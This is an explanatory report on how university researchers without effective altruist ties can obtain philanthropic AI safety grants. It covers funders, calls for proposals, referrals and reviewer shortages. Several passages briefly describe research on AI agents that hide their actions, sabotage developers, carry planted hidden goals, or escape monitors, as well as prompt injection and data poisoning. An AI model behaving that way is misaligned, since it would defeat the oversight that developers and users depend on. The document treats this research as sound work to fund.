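# Access to philanthropic AI safety grants for university researchers outside the effective altruist network

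## Who funds AI safety research, and who counts as an outsider

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems, including ones more capable than today's, from causing serious harm. Much of it is computer science. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities, try to work out what happens inside neural networks, and look for training methods that make models honest and open to correction. A smaller part, AI governance, concerns laws, treaties and company rules. Companies and governments pay for some of this work. Most of the philanthropic money comes from a few funders, most of which have roots in the effective altruism movement.

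Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. It took shape around 2010 among philosophers in Oxford and charity analysts in the United States. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, the largest of the funders, described its goal as "using reason and evidence to help others as much as possible" in an interview with Ben Smith, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) lists causes ranging from bed nets and cheap eye surgery to AI safety and the welfare of shrimp. The movement lost much of its standing in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange of its best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed. Berger told Smith that the label now has "a lot of baggage" and that many of Coefficient's staff come from outside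 EA, though Coefficient still pays for much of the movement's infrastructure. It is therefore hard to say exactly who belongs to the movement. For questions of access, a community funder is one whose staff, advisers or donors come largely from EA or from the linked circle concerned with existential risk (threats to humanity's survival).

Effective altruist donors came to fund computer science because of how they choose causes. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) gives three tests: a cause should be important, neglected by other donors relative to its importance, and tractable, so that money can achieve something. Coefficient began funding work on AI in 2015, when few other philanthropists did. A year later its co-founder Holden Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) at 10% or more within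 20 years, and wrote that misuse or an accident could then be a global catastrophe. On this reasoning, the stakes were large enough to justify attention even at a modest probability. The field also met the test of neglect, since donors gave it only about $9 million in total in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that gets most of its own money from Coefficient.

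Tractability was the weak point. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger recalled that the early grants felt "highly speculative" and that the field lacked both talent and a clear strategy. Coefficient responded by mainly funding training programmes and young research centres. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a side project of some students linked to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The project became MATS, a fellowship that now takes several cohorts a year, each of around 100 scholars, and accepts 4–7% of applicants. So a good part of the field developed alongside universities, in organisations that the funders had helped start and whose people they knew.

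### The main funders and their scale

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is the best public overview of AI safety funding. Manifund, an online platform for grants, last updated it on 1 November 2026, and many of its numbers are estimates.

| Funder | Source of money | AI safety giving in 2025 | 2026 | Typical recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $409 million | About $1 billion planned | Research nonprofits, training programmes, some university groups |
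| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | About $60 million | $200 million, an early target | Organisations |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz | $35 million | $64 million | Organisations, mostly nonprofit |
| Long-Term Future Fund, replaced in August 2026 by the Transformative AI Fund | Donations from individuals and larger funders | $1.2 million | About $4 million | Individuals and new projects |

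Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest funder. Its $409 million is the sum of two public lists: 189 grants worth $324.3 million from its fund for transformative AI and 43 worth $85.0 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks. The lists are incomplete. Manifund points out that Coefficient put its 2025 commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding at $351 million, which is already more than the first list's total. Still, Coefficient privately gave 80,000 Hours a figure of over $400 million, so the order of magnitude is right.

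Coefficient Giving reported that its technical AI safety team, the relevant one for computer scientists, made more than 200 grants totaling $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024. The 2025 total was a little under two-fifths of the $409 million, and the average grant was somewhat less than $800,000. Berger credited much of the growth to a request for proposals (RFP), a public call in which a funder says what it wants to support and how to apply.

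The 2026 figure is less certain. In a passage about AI safety, 80,000 Hours writes that Coefficient plans to spend over $1 billion, but Manifund describes the same sum as an allocation to "catastrophic risks", which could include some biosecurity. In March Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically this year, but it has evidently risen. By mid-October the two public lists showed about $287 million for 2026, excluding three large commitments: $160 million to an organisation named Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to the research nonprofit Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. If all three belong to 2026, the known total is around $527 million, about half of the planned amount. Smith reports that Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion this year, but that covers all its causes, including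 global health.

Coefficient accounts for roughly 70% of the 2025 funding in Manifund's figures. Its share looks lower for 2026, at somewhat over half, because new funders have arrived. Applicants rejected by Coefficient can try other funders, but some of that money also comes from Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient's. He paid for $29.0 million of the $63.1 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round.

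The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has no large permanent grantmaking staff. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, started paying for it in 2019, and part-time recommenders, twelve of them in 2026, advise on who should get the money. It gave between $33 million and $41 million a year from 2023 to 2025. The main 2026 round came to 115 grants for 114 organisations, or about $550,000 each. Longview Philanthropy works differently again: it is mostly an adviser, which designs giving plans for rich donors and recommends grants to them. Its AI giving more than doubled in 2025, to over $60 million. (A larger figure in circulation, $75 million, covers all of Longview's causes, and the $200 million target for 2026 comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down.)

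The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) handled small grants to individuals until it closed in August 2026, so older guides for applicants are out of date on this point. Its managers wanted to spend their time on other work, and grants to individuals had proved legally awkward for the charity that housed the fund. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the notice announcing its successor, reports that the LTFF made more than 820 grants over nine years, worth just under $35 million in total. That averages about $43,000 a grant, and the total is less than a tenth of what Coefficient gave in 2025 alone. The LTFF also mattered to newcomers because, as one of its outgoing managers wrote in *Closing the LTFF*, people with early projects could apply at any time "without needing an introduction". The manager hoped to see that preserved.

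The new Transformative AI Fund started with about $1 million. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page says that grants usually range from $10,000 to $150,000 and that applications are always open. Nobody can yet tell whether the fund will be as approachable as the LTFF. Manifund found none of its grants in the public database by November, and Giving What We Can, which advises donors, declined in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* to apply its assessment of the old fund to the new one.

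More money is coming. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, and the Astralis Foundation, based in Britain and Sweden, each expect to give up to about $100 million in 2026, mostly to projects they find for themselves. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of Stripe that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could together give $37–100 billion a year. Nobody knows how much of that would go to AI safety, let alone to universities.

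### How a university researcher pays for research

A university usually pays a professor's salary but not the cost of a research team, so the professor has to raise that money. The professor who leads a project, called the principal investigator, writes the proposal, chooses whom to hire and answers for the results. The grant pays for PhD students' stipends and often their tuition, the salaries of postdocs (researchers on short contracts after the doctorate), computing and travel. In the United States it may also cover the professor's summer salary, which many university contracts leave out. Universities add a percentage to these direct costs for buildings and administration. This addition is known as indirect costs or overhead, and some funders cap it.

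The principal investigator usually cannot sign for a grant, because the university is the legal recipient. Its sponsored-research office checks the budget, negotiates the terms and signs. Because this takes time, the office often wants the finished proposal several days before the funder's deadline. Taking on a PhD student with a one-year grant is also risky, because a PhD in the United States commonly takes five years or more and the professor may not find funding for the remaining years.

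Government agencies such as the US National Science Foundation fit university grant procedures well. They publish a call with a standard budget form, and panels of academics review the proposals. Community funders built their procedures largely around young nonprofits and individuals. The Transformative AI Fund, for instance, makes grants directly to people, which suits someone leaving a job to start a project but is less useful to a professor whose students are on the university's payroll.

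### What "outside the network" can mean

An outside researcher is a university researcher with no personal or institutional ties to the EA community, regardless of their views on AI risk. A personal tie can be as ordinary as a former colleague who is now a grantmaker, or a former student who went through MATS, where over 80% of alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security by the programme's own count. A professor whose university has a community-funded centre has an institutional tie, because colleagues there know how the funders think, even if the professor has never met one.

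People also call researchers outsiders for not sharing the community's view of AI risk, or for working on something the funder does not support. People who complain about access tend not to separate these reasons from a lack of ties to the community, but the three call for different remedies.

The question of access for outside researchers concerns people like Ruth Hallam, a hypothetical associate professor of computer science at a public university in Ohio. Hallam builds monitors, programs that watch other software and stop it when it does something forbidden. She has come to think that advanced AI could escape human control, and she wants to test whether her monitors catch an AI agent that hides what it is doing. Nobody at any community funder has heard of her, and none of her co-authors works in AI safety. If a funder rejects her proposal and backs an equally good one from someone its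 staff know, she loses the grant because she lacks those ties.

In another version of the story, Hallam spent two summers at a safety nonprofit in Berkeley and is on first-name terms with several grantmakers, but she thinks talk of human extinction is overblown. She wants better monitors because careless AI agents delete customers' files. Her experiment may be the same as before. She is well connected, but her belief sets her apart. A funder might still hesitate, perhaps worrying that she would drift towards studying accidental file deletion and away from deliberate concealment. An introduction would not settle that worry, because it involves a judgement about her aims.

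Or suppose Hallam asks for money to build a model that reads chest X-rays in rural clinics. A funder of AI safety will refuse, even if the project is excellent and whoever she knows. Some mismatches are harder to spot. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) publicised a Coefficient call, worth $10–30 million, on global health in an era of transformative AI. The notice said that this was not an "AI for good" call for new tools aimed at specific health outcomes, so the X-ray model would not fit, although the topic suggests it might. A researcher who missed that sentence could easily blame a rejection on not knowing the right people.

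The three are easy to confuse because they often occur together. Someone who worries about catastrophic risk is more likely to read the forums where funders post, attend the same events, and pick a topic on the funders' lists. A low share of outsiders among grantees would therefore prove little about the effect of ties, since many outsiders may have proposed work on other topics or never applied. A fair test would compare proposals of equal quality on the same topic from applicants who differ only in their ties. Public grant lists don't allow this comparison because they omit rejected applicants.

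## Finding a call and writing the application

Coefficient Giving's staff find most grantees themselves and only occasionally run open calls, according to its *Grantmaking Process*. Around 2023 the organization, then called Open Philanthropy, already said on its website that it expected to fund "very few proposals" from unsolicited contact. For a professor whom nobody there knows, an open call is the obvious way to seek funding. How useful it is depends on when calls appear, who hears of them, and what applicants have to write.

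### The 2025 technical safety call

The most relevant call for computer scientists has been Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) on technical AI safety, published in early February. The funder expected to spend about $40 million over five months, and more if it received enough good applications. The call listed 21 research areas in five groups. Topics included attacking models to find their weak points, studying whether models deceive the people testing them, and reading a model's internal states. Projects had to study large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) or produce insights that could plausibly apply to them.

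Open Philanthropy starred eight of the areas to show that it was especially eager to fund them, marked three with a dagger to show a high bar, and left ten unmarked. It advised applicants with a choice of topics to avoid the daggered areas, which were "new moonshots" for aligning superintelligence, more transparent model designs, and conceptual work on AI risk. A newcomer could easily have guessed these preferences wrongly. For example, a theorist with a bold idea might have read "new moonshots" as an invitation. Open Philanthropy also admitted that the list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew, so a good topic could be missing because nobody on the staff knew much about it.

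An application to Open Philanthropy started with a 300-word expression of interest (EOI), submitted by the project lead. PhD students could apply, and there was no limit on the number of EOIs a person could send. Open Philanthropy expected to reply within two weeks. It asked some applicants to revise and resubmit, and if it wanted to pursue an idea, it invited a full proposal with a research plan, a timeline, a budget and a description of the applicant's organisation. For a small grant, the proposal and a short video call would probably be enough. For a larger one, staff wanted to discuss their main doubts with the applicant. They aimed to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, with overhead capped at 10% of direct costs. They could pay for computing, a project lasting six months to two years, or a new professor's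 start-up package.

Universities waited longer for their money than those promised times. Open Philanthropy recommended sending the full proposal within six weeks of the invitation, and an applicant who took all six would have had a decision about four months after sending the EOI. Payment then took a median of 50 days for US universities in 2024, compared with 22 for other US nonprofits, according to Coefficient Giving. At that pace, a US university would have received the money about five and a half months after sending the EOI. A typical Coefficient investigation takes around 20 hours of the applicant's time.

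Open Philanthropy also warned applicants that staff might ask how their proposal related to two threat models, the scenarios behind its decision to fund this work. In one, companies and governments give important work to AI agents of roughly human ability, and some of the agents have goals that conflict with those of their developers and users. In the other, AI becomes far more capable than people, and safety methods stop working because they relied on the AI being unable to outsmart its overseers.

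Open Philanthropy encouraged applications from newcomers, including people who had "barely thought about" the research areas, and said that researchers new to safety had done useful work before. It announced the call on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read, and described it there as partly an experiment to gauge demand. People could send an expression of interest even if they were unsure whether they would accept the money.

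### How it differs from a federal proposal

Most American computer scientists learned to write proposals for the National Science Foundation (NSF) or a similar agency, and the 2025 call differs from the standard NSF format at nearly every step.

| | Standard NSF research proposal | 2025 technical safety call |
|---|---|---|
| First document | Complete proposal, with a project description of up to 15 pages | EOI of 300 words |
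| Other required parts | One-page summary, references, budget and justification, biographical sketches, other funding, facilities, data management plan | After an invitation: timeline, budget, organisational details |
| Who judges | Outside academics, usually on a panel, advise a programme officer | A staff investigator makes the case to senior staff |
| Main tests | Intellectual merit and broader impacts | Fit with a research area and with the threat models |
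| When to apply | Fixed dates for many programmes, any time for some | A single window of about ten weeks |
| Wait | Often around six months | About two weeks for a first answer, then about two months after the full proposal |

The short form helps outsiders because a professor can write 300 words in an afternoon and learn within weeks whether anyone is interested, whereas a failed NSF proposal takes weeks of work and half a year of waiting. But the long form also helps them, because fifteen pages give a panel plenty of science to judge even if no one on it has heard of the applicant. A reader with only half a page may rely more on what they already know about the person or on what a reference tells them.

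Much of what a professor knows about grant writing still applies. A proposal needs a precise question, experiments that could fail, a sensible comparison and a budget tied to the work. Arguing from novelty is the habit most likely to mislead. NSF reviewers ask whether a project advances knowledge, so a gap in the literature is a good reason to do it. But many such gaps have no bearing on whether people can control advanced AI, so a community funder wants a theory of change, an explanation of how the result would lead to the outcome the funder cares about.

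A federal applicant asks for one sum and defends it, but Coefficient's investigators also ask what the applicant would do with a different amount. They also want to hear about likely difficulties, which some academics will have learned to play down in front of a panel.

A professor may also read "eligibility" too narrowly. In an NSF call it mostly concerns who may apply, but in Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the companion guide to the 21 technical AI safety (TAIS) areas, it concerns research design. Ruth Hallam's monitors, for example, would have fitted under control evaluations, a starred area in which researchers assume that a model is trying to sabotage its developers and test whether the safeguards stop it. She would have needed realistic tasks, a set of safeguards, and a red team (people playing the attacker) with a harmful goal. Her monitors would have been ineligible under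 another starred area, "alternatives to adversarial training", because there the funder wanted to improve a single model and ruled out systems that watch it from outside.

### One project for two readers

Paul Denner, a hypothetical colleague of Hallam's, would have suited that second area. He has spent ten years making image classifiers robust to small malicious changes in a picture. The usual method is adversarial training, which means finding inputs that make the model fail and training it on them. Language models accept too many possible inputs for anyone to search them all, so latent adversarial training instead disturbs the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) and trains it to behave well anyway.

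Current methods add a disturbance *δ* to the vector of activations *h* and keep *δ* inside a ball, ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*, so that *h* + *δ* stays close to states the model really reaches. Denner would like to use an ellipsoid, *δ*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹*δ* ≤ *ε*², where *Σ* is the covariance of activations measured on real text. The disturbance could then go further in directions where real activations vary more. The guide suggests a change of this kind as an example project.

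For an NSF panel, Denner might summarise it like this:

> Latent adversarial training improves the robustness of language models, but existing methods constrain the adversary to a ball of fixed radius. The effect of other constraint sets is poorly understood. We will derive robustness guarantees for ellipsoidal sets, compare them with the standard method on three open models and five attack benchmarks, and release our code. The project will train two PhD students and provide material for a new graduate course.

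And for Open Philanthropy:

> An AI agent may sabotage its developers only in situations so rare that testing never produces them. Latent adversarial training does not require developers to find a failure before training it away, but current versions search too close to familiar activations and may miss these cases. We will widen the search in the directions where real activations vary most. To test this, we will plant a hidden goal in an agent, train it without access to the trigger, and measure whether it still carries out sabotage over many steps. If our method does no better than the standard one after six months, we will stop and publish the result.

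Both versions have the same technical idea, but the second has a theory of change that a reader can dispute at each step. Dangerous states might not lie in the directions where activations vary most, or a defence that removes a planted goal might fail against a goal that arose during training. A good full proposal would include those doubts. The theorem and the graduate course may be worth having, but they matter little to this reader.

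Writing for a different reader also affects the experiment. Many robustness benchmarks test whether a model answers a request it should refuse. Open Philanthropy was more interested in "competent violations", where a model pursues a forbidden goal effectively, for instance across several steps, because it expected simple mistakes to become rarer as models improved. Denner would need a different test from the one his field normally uses, so rewording the abstract just before the deadline would not be enough.

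He could learn nearly all of this from the guide, which gives eligibility criteria, optional extras and example projects for each area. It is much more specific than most federal calls, but it assumes some reading that an academic in another field is unlikely to have done, including posts from the community's forums. Other funders help applicants later in the process. In the first round of the Alignment Project, a research fund, staff at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) shortlisted 101 proposals and then worked with those applicants to sharpen their theories of change. This gives an outsider with a good idea but a clumsy account of its purpose a better chance, provided the proposal is shortlisted.

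At Coefficient, applicants get much of their help through conversations with staff. Mendel (2025), in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, wrote that he spent most of his time as a grantmaker there trying to get better proposals, by writing calls, pitching research agendas to promising people and encouraging applicants to be more ambitious. When the researcher Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 for computing, several conversations led to a $1 million grant for Gross and a colleague. A researcher who isn't already in touch with staff may never learn that a larger request would be welcome, because staff have little time for such conversations. Coefficient Giving's late-2025 job advert, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, described a technical team of three grantmakers who had to "aggressively triage" even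 promising proposals.

### How people hear of a call

A fund's own records would be the best evidence of how applicants find it, but few of these records are public. *November 2020* (2020), the Long-Term Future Fund's report on one grant round, is a partial exception. The fund received three times as many applications as in the previous round and twice as many high-quality ones, judged by its managers' average scores. The managers guessed that the main cause was better outreach, particularly through the job board and newsletter of 80,000 Hours, the effective altruist careers organisation. To check, they added an optional question to the application form asking how applicants had heard of the fund.

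Those ratios give some indication of the quality of the applications the outreach brought in. Suppose the earlier round had 60 applications, 20 of them good, and the new one had 180, 40 of them good. One in six of the extra 120 applications was good, compared with one in three before. If the fund's usual applicants came in the same numbers as before, the additional applications were half as likely to score well, whatever the true totals. The outreach still doubled the number of good proposals, though the fund had more applications to read. The result is weaker evidence about outsiders, because people who read an effective altruist newsletter already have some contact with the movement.

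Similar channels are still in use. The 2025 call was announced on LessWrong, and an opportunities board on effective altruism's main website listed Coefficient's AI governance call as *Request for Proposals*. The listing includes more engagement with EA among the benefits of applying, which would confuse a professor who only wants to pay a postdoc. The board also carried *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, a call from Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that mainly funds academic research. People who follow the community therefore also hear about grants from funders outside it.

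Universities pass on some calls to their faculty. Arizona State University's notice about the global health call went out in June 2026, about two months before the deadline. In March, UC Santa Cruz told science faculty in *Open call* about Coefficient funding for building the field of AI risk, with an average grant of around $300,000. The University of Washington's centre for demography and ecology (CSDE) posted *New Coefficient Giving funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk*. These notices show that at least some research offices know about Coefficient. However, none of the three was for a technical safety research project, and the notices don't show how many professors read them in full.

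The response to the Alignment Project suggests that many institutions will answer a well-publicised call. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, an average of fewer than two per institution, so the applications did not come only from a few well-connected centres. Government backing may have helped, since a research office is more likely to forward a notice from a state institute than one from an unfamiliar charity. The number of institutions does not show how many applicants already had ties to the community.

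### Which calls are open in December 2026

Professors plan around annual deadlines, but community funders' calls often don't return each year. The Long-Term Future Fund also had this problem when it made grants in fixed rounds. Jonas Vollmer (2021) announced the end of those rounds in *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime!* One commenter knew of people who had moved on to less valuable work because no round was open when they needed it. Another, an academic, said that conventional funders want applications far ahead, so he needed to know early whether to apply to them as well. One of the fund's evaluators replied that he would have no qualms about funding a project 6–12 months in advance.

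In the 2025 job advert, Coefficient Giving hoped to reopen the technical call and perhaps keep it open permanently, but it does not appear to have done so by early December 2026. Another call is probably coming, because MATS's August page *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* lists drafting a section of a "future RFP" among the tasks for fellows on the technical team. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance closed on 25 January. Neither call has a public date for its next round.

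Staff explained the change in a forum post from the spring, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). They now expect transformative AI sooner and see important gaps for which they have had no good applications, so they look for a suitable founder and help that person start an organisation. This takes more staff time per dollar than answering applications, and they closed a call to free up the time. They would rather do both and are hiring so that they can. The choice may well be right for the field, but for outside researchers it means that staff spend less time on open applications and more on a search that is likely to begin among people the staff have heard of.

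Hallam would find two Coefficient Giving programmes that have recently been taking applications, but neither suits a study of monitors. One accepts proposals at any time for building capacity in the field, such as training programmes and events. The other, *Project Tailwind*, was open in September and is for people who want to found ambitious new initiatives. She could also write to the staff unprompted, but the odds are probably poor. Coefficient's science and global health research team reports funding about 1–2% of unsolicited proposals, according to a Coefficient page reproduced on the grant-search site Granted AI. The technical safety team's rate may differ.

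Two calls from other funders closed in October. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer. The initial application took under an hour for anyone who already had an idea. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* gave priority to people who would work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin, which puts most professors with a lab elsewhere at a disadvantage.

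The more promising openings for a project like Hallam's are fairly new. One is the Transformative AI Fund, which accepts applications at any time. Another, described in Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, is a platform where several funders consider the same application. The form has four required sections, takes a few minutes, and can be edited after submission. According to Manifund, the platform aims to run four rounds a year, with money from Tallinn and Moskovitz among others, so an applicant who misses one round should not have to wait long for the next.

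Smaller awards are available for particular costs. In August the AI company Thinking Machines offered up to $50,000 in credits on its model-training service for safety research on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Hallam's PhD students can apply for the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* until 20 December if they study how AI systems cooperate or come into conflict. The application is a CV, a two-page proposal and a few short questions. Fellows get $7,000 a year for computing and conferences, but no tuition or stipend, so Hallam would have to find money for those elsewhere.

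## How referrals and personal knowledge affect decisions

A grantmaker reading Ruth Hallam's 300-word application has to judge whether the experiment is worth doing and whether Hallam can do it. The application helps mostly with the first question. To answer the second, the grantmaker will probably ask someone they already trust, but none of those people have met her. Hazell (2026) wrote *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* after two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team. He counts judgement of people among the skills the job needs, because a plan can look sound on paper and still be beyond the team proposing it.

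### References, advisers and introductions

In 2022 Open Philanthropy had no formal referral system for two of its fellowships, one for student organisers and one for people early in their careers. Asya Bergal, who worked on both, explained on the EA Forum that one member of staff led each application and generally consulted references or advisers, such as colleagues or people at organisations close to Open Philanthropy. Staff relied on this advice most in unfamiliar fields. Few professors would have applied for either fellowship, but a professor seeking a grant in an unfamiliar specialism could expect the same treatment, and the result would then depend a good deal on whom the staff happened to ask.

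Bergal also chaired the LTFF, where she handled borderline policy projects in much the same way, asking people who worked in policy and giving more weight to those whose judgement she trusted. They knew things she didn't and had a stake in the answer, since one badly run project can damage the standing of others. But she found that they disagreed surprisingly often about which projects were good, so "the particular choice of advisors here makes a big difference".

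The fund sometimes rejected a project because of what somebody had said about the applicant in private. To protect that person, it did not tell the applicant who had spoken or what they had said. Confidentiality makes referees more candid, but it also prevents applicants from correcting referees' mistakes. If a former colleague described an applicant as unreliable because of a project that had actually failed when its funding ran out, the applicant would have no chance to explain. Applicants whom the fund's contacts don't know run less risk of this, but they also have nobody to recommend them.

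Personal knowledge can matter before anyone applies. In active grantmaking, staff look for people and propose projects to them. This could benefit outside researchers if the grantmaker starts from a topic, reads the literature and writes to its authors. Hazell thinks even a week of such searching, in an area that no one on the team had properly examined, could turn up exciting opportunities. But a grantmaker who starts by asking friends for names will mostly hear about people those friends know.

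Manifund gives budgets to individuals called regrantors, who choose the grant recipients themselves. *Regranting in 2026* puts the total so far at $5.2 million. One regrantor, Joel Becker, gave $7,200 in October 2023 for Rob Long's research on AI consciousness. Becker wrote that Long was among the world's top experts on the subject, had good professional connections at AI companies, and was asking for little more than a desk and access to models. Someone new to the field might have needed weeks to reach that view, which is hard to justify for a $7,200 grant. Regrantors' reasons can be very short. Gavin Leech gave $5,000 to Apart Research, which trains newcomers to AI safety, and his explanation on Manifund starts with "I like Apart; I like their results".

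Whether regranting helps outsiders depends on who the regrantors are. A professor of computer security with a regranting budget would know dozens of researchers whom Coefficient's staff have never met, but a regrantor from the funder's own circle would know few researchers who are new to the staff.

### FAR.AI's nominated grants

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit in Berkeley, has run a grant programme, funded with $12 million from Open Philanthropy, that considered only researchers "nominated by experts with a strong track record". It gave "limited evaluation capacity" as the reason. Its *Grantmaking* page describes the programme as support for academics and independent researchers, so it was meant for people like Hallam, but she could not apply. FAR.AI did not publish the experts' names or explain how a researcher might come to their attention.

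FAR.AI lists four grantees, all at universities:

- Nicholas Tomlin, at UC Berkeley, works on explaining the decisions of AI systems that outperform people, beginning with chess and Go, where such systems already exist.
- Wenbo Guo, at UC Santa Barbara, is building automated tests that attack language models, with AI agents writing the hostile prompts.
- Ashwinee Panda, at the University of Maryland, looks for ways to stop attackers from undoing a model's safety training, whether through clever prompts or through further training.
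- Florian Tramèr, at ETH Zurich, has a broad project on robustness that includes poisoned training data, model theft and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads).

These topics would suit any large conference on machine learning or computer security. Nomination evidently can bring money to ordinary academic research, and some of the nominators may themselves have been professors with no connection to effective altruism. The list does not show whether the four had ties to the community beforehand or how large the grants were. Coefficient's technical grants averaged a little under $800,000 in 2025. Four grants of that size would total about $3 million, a quarter of the money available.

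FAR.AI promised public requests for proposals "soon". That promise was still on the page in June 2026, and no public call appears to have followed by early December. FAR.AI was not short of money in general. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others committed money to it during 2025, which it planned to spend on its own research and on building the field. A public call would have required people to read the applications, and FAR.AI seems to have put its efforts elsewhere.

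### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders decide

The Survival and Flourishing Fund accepts applications from organisations that nobody has nominated, but it too relies on a small group of people to judge them. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names nine of the twelve recommenders for 2025. Two of them, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, both lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations. A separate fairness track included people further from that field, such as Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, and Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face. Recommenders on the fairness track might know an applicant from AI ethics whom nobody on the main track knows.

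Each recommender estimates how valuable successive amounts of money would be to each applicant. Software then simulates how the recommender would spend a given budget. The recommenders meet, vote on which applications to discuss, and revise their estimates until the end of the last meeting. Jaan Tallinn or another funder decides how much money to entrust to each recommender's judgement. In one earlier round, worth $21.29 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund also let funders adjust the final amounts.

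This design gives more weight to one recommender's strong support than to agreement among recommenders. Suppose three recommenders score Hallam's project 9, 3 and 3 out of 10. A panel that averaged the scores would get 5 and might well reject it. Under SFF's method, the recommender who gave it a 9 can put much of their own share of the budget into it, whatever the other two think. An outsider therefore has to convince only one recommender, but having a friend among the recommenders also helps an applicant more than having one on an ordinary panel.

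Recommenders know that applicants may try to exploit the use of referrals and personal knowledge. Mowshowitz, who has taken part since 2021, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that SFF has been unusually good at shutting out people who try to game the process. He had worried that having money to recommend would make the people around him less honest with him, but reports that this hasn't happened so far.

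### Too few people to read the proposals

Funders mostly say they rely on people they know because they are short of staff. Hazell estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He spent about 20 minutes on the estimate in March 2026 and has low confidence in it. Including managers and advisers would raise it to perhaps 70–90. If Coefficient alone gives away the $1 billion it plans to this year, each of the 30 to 60 would be responsible for at least $17–33 million. That amount could rise much further. 80,000 Hours puts all philanthropic funding for AI safety up to mid-2026 at under $5 billion, and thinks the field could soon receive that much every year.

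At Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund "either get rejected outright or sit in the queue", mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. He did this work himself, but he was writing to recruit more grantmakers, and his experience was in governance. Evidence from the technical side supports his account. According to *New roles on my team* (2023), all three people who had handled Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants left for other roles in 2021, and for a while nobody was in overall charge. In September 2023 the team had one full-time grantmaker and no open application for technical research. By late 2025 it still had only three grantmakers.

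The LTFF had even less staff time for each application. Its managers answered questions from the public in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023). The fund had evaluated more than 1,000 applications between January 2022 and April 2023, and one manager estimated that its staff amounted to about one and a half full-time people. That allows roughly four hours per application, even if the staff did nothing else. In the vast majority of cases, one manager judged each application and the chair then did a quick check. The managers had been too busy to discuss most grants with one another, so a colleague who knew the applicant's field might never have seen the proposal.

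Funders outside the field also have trouble evaluating applications. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), published on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the blog's grant programme, which covers many causes, funded 42 of 654 applications. The programme turned down some good ideas because its evaluators could not look into them deeply enough to feel comfortable.

The shortage is real and explains why funders want an easy way to narrow the field, but it does not explain why they should use nominations. A funder with plenty of money and few staff could pay academics to review proposals, as science agencies do, or offer small pilot grants to researchers it doesn't know and see what they produce. Both take time to organise, and outside reviewers may not share the funder's priorities. But FAR.AI had $12 million and a limited number of grants to make, and hiring a few reviewers would have cost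 a small fraction of that.

### Why a stranger needs a better proposal

Grantmakers will tend to fund applicants they know more often than strangers, even if they have no wish to favour friends. Economists call this statistical discrimination, and a small model shows how it works.

Let the quality *q* of proposals follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, for known applicants and strangers alike. The funder can't observe *q*. It sees a signal *s* = *q* + *e*, where *e* is random noise with mean 0 and variance *v*. For a known applicant the noise is small, say *v* = 0.25, because the funder has seen earlier work and can ask mutual acquaintances. For a stranger it is larger, say *v* = 1. A sensible funder doesn't take the signal at face value, since an impressive proposal may owe something to luck or good writing. Its best estimate of quality is

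*E*[*q* | *s*] = *s* / (1 + *v*).

The noisier the signal, the further the estimate moves towards the average of 0. Suppose Hallam and a well-known researcher both send proposals with a signal of 1.5. The funder estimates the well-known researcher's quality at 1.5 / 1.25 = 1.2 and Hallam's at 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. If the bar for funding is 1.0, only the well-known researcher gets the grant.

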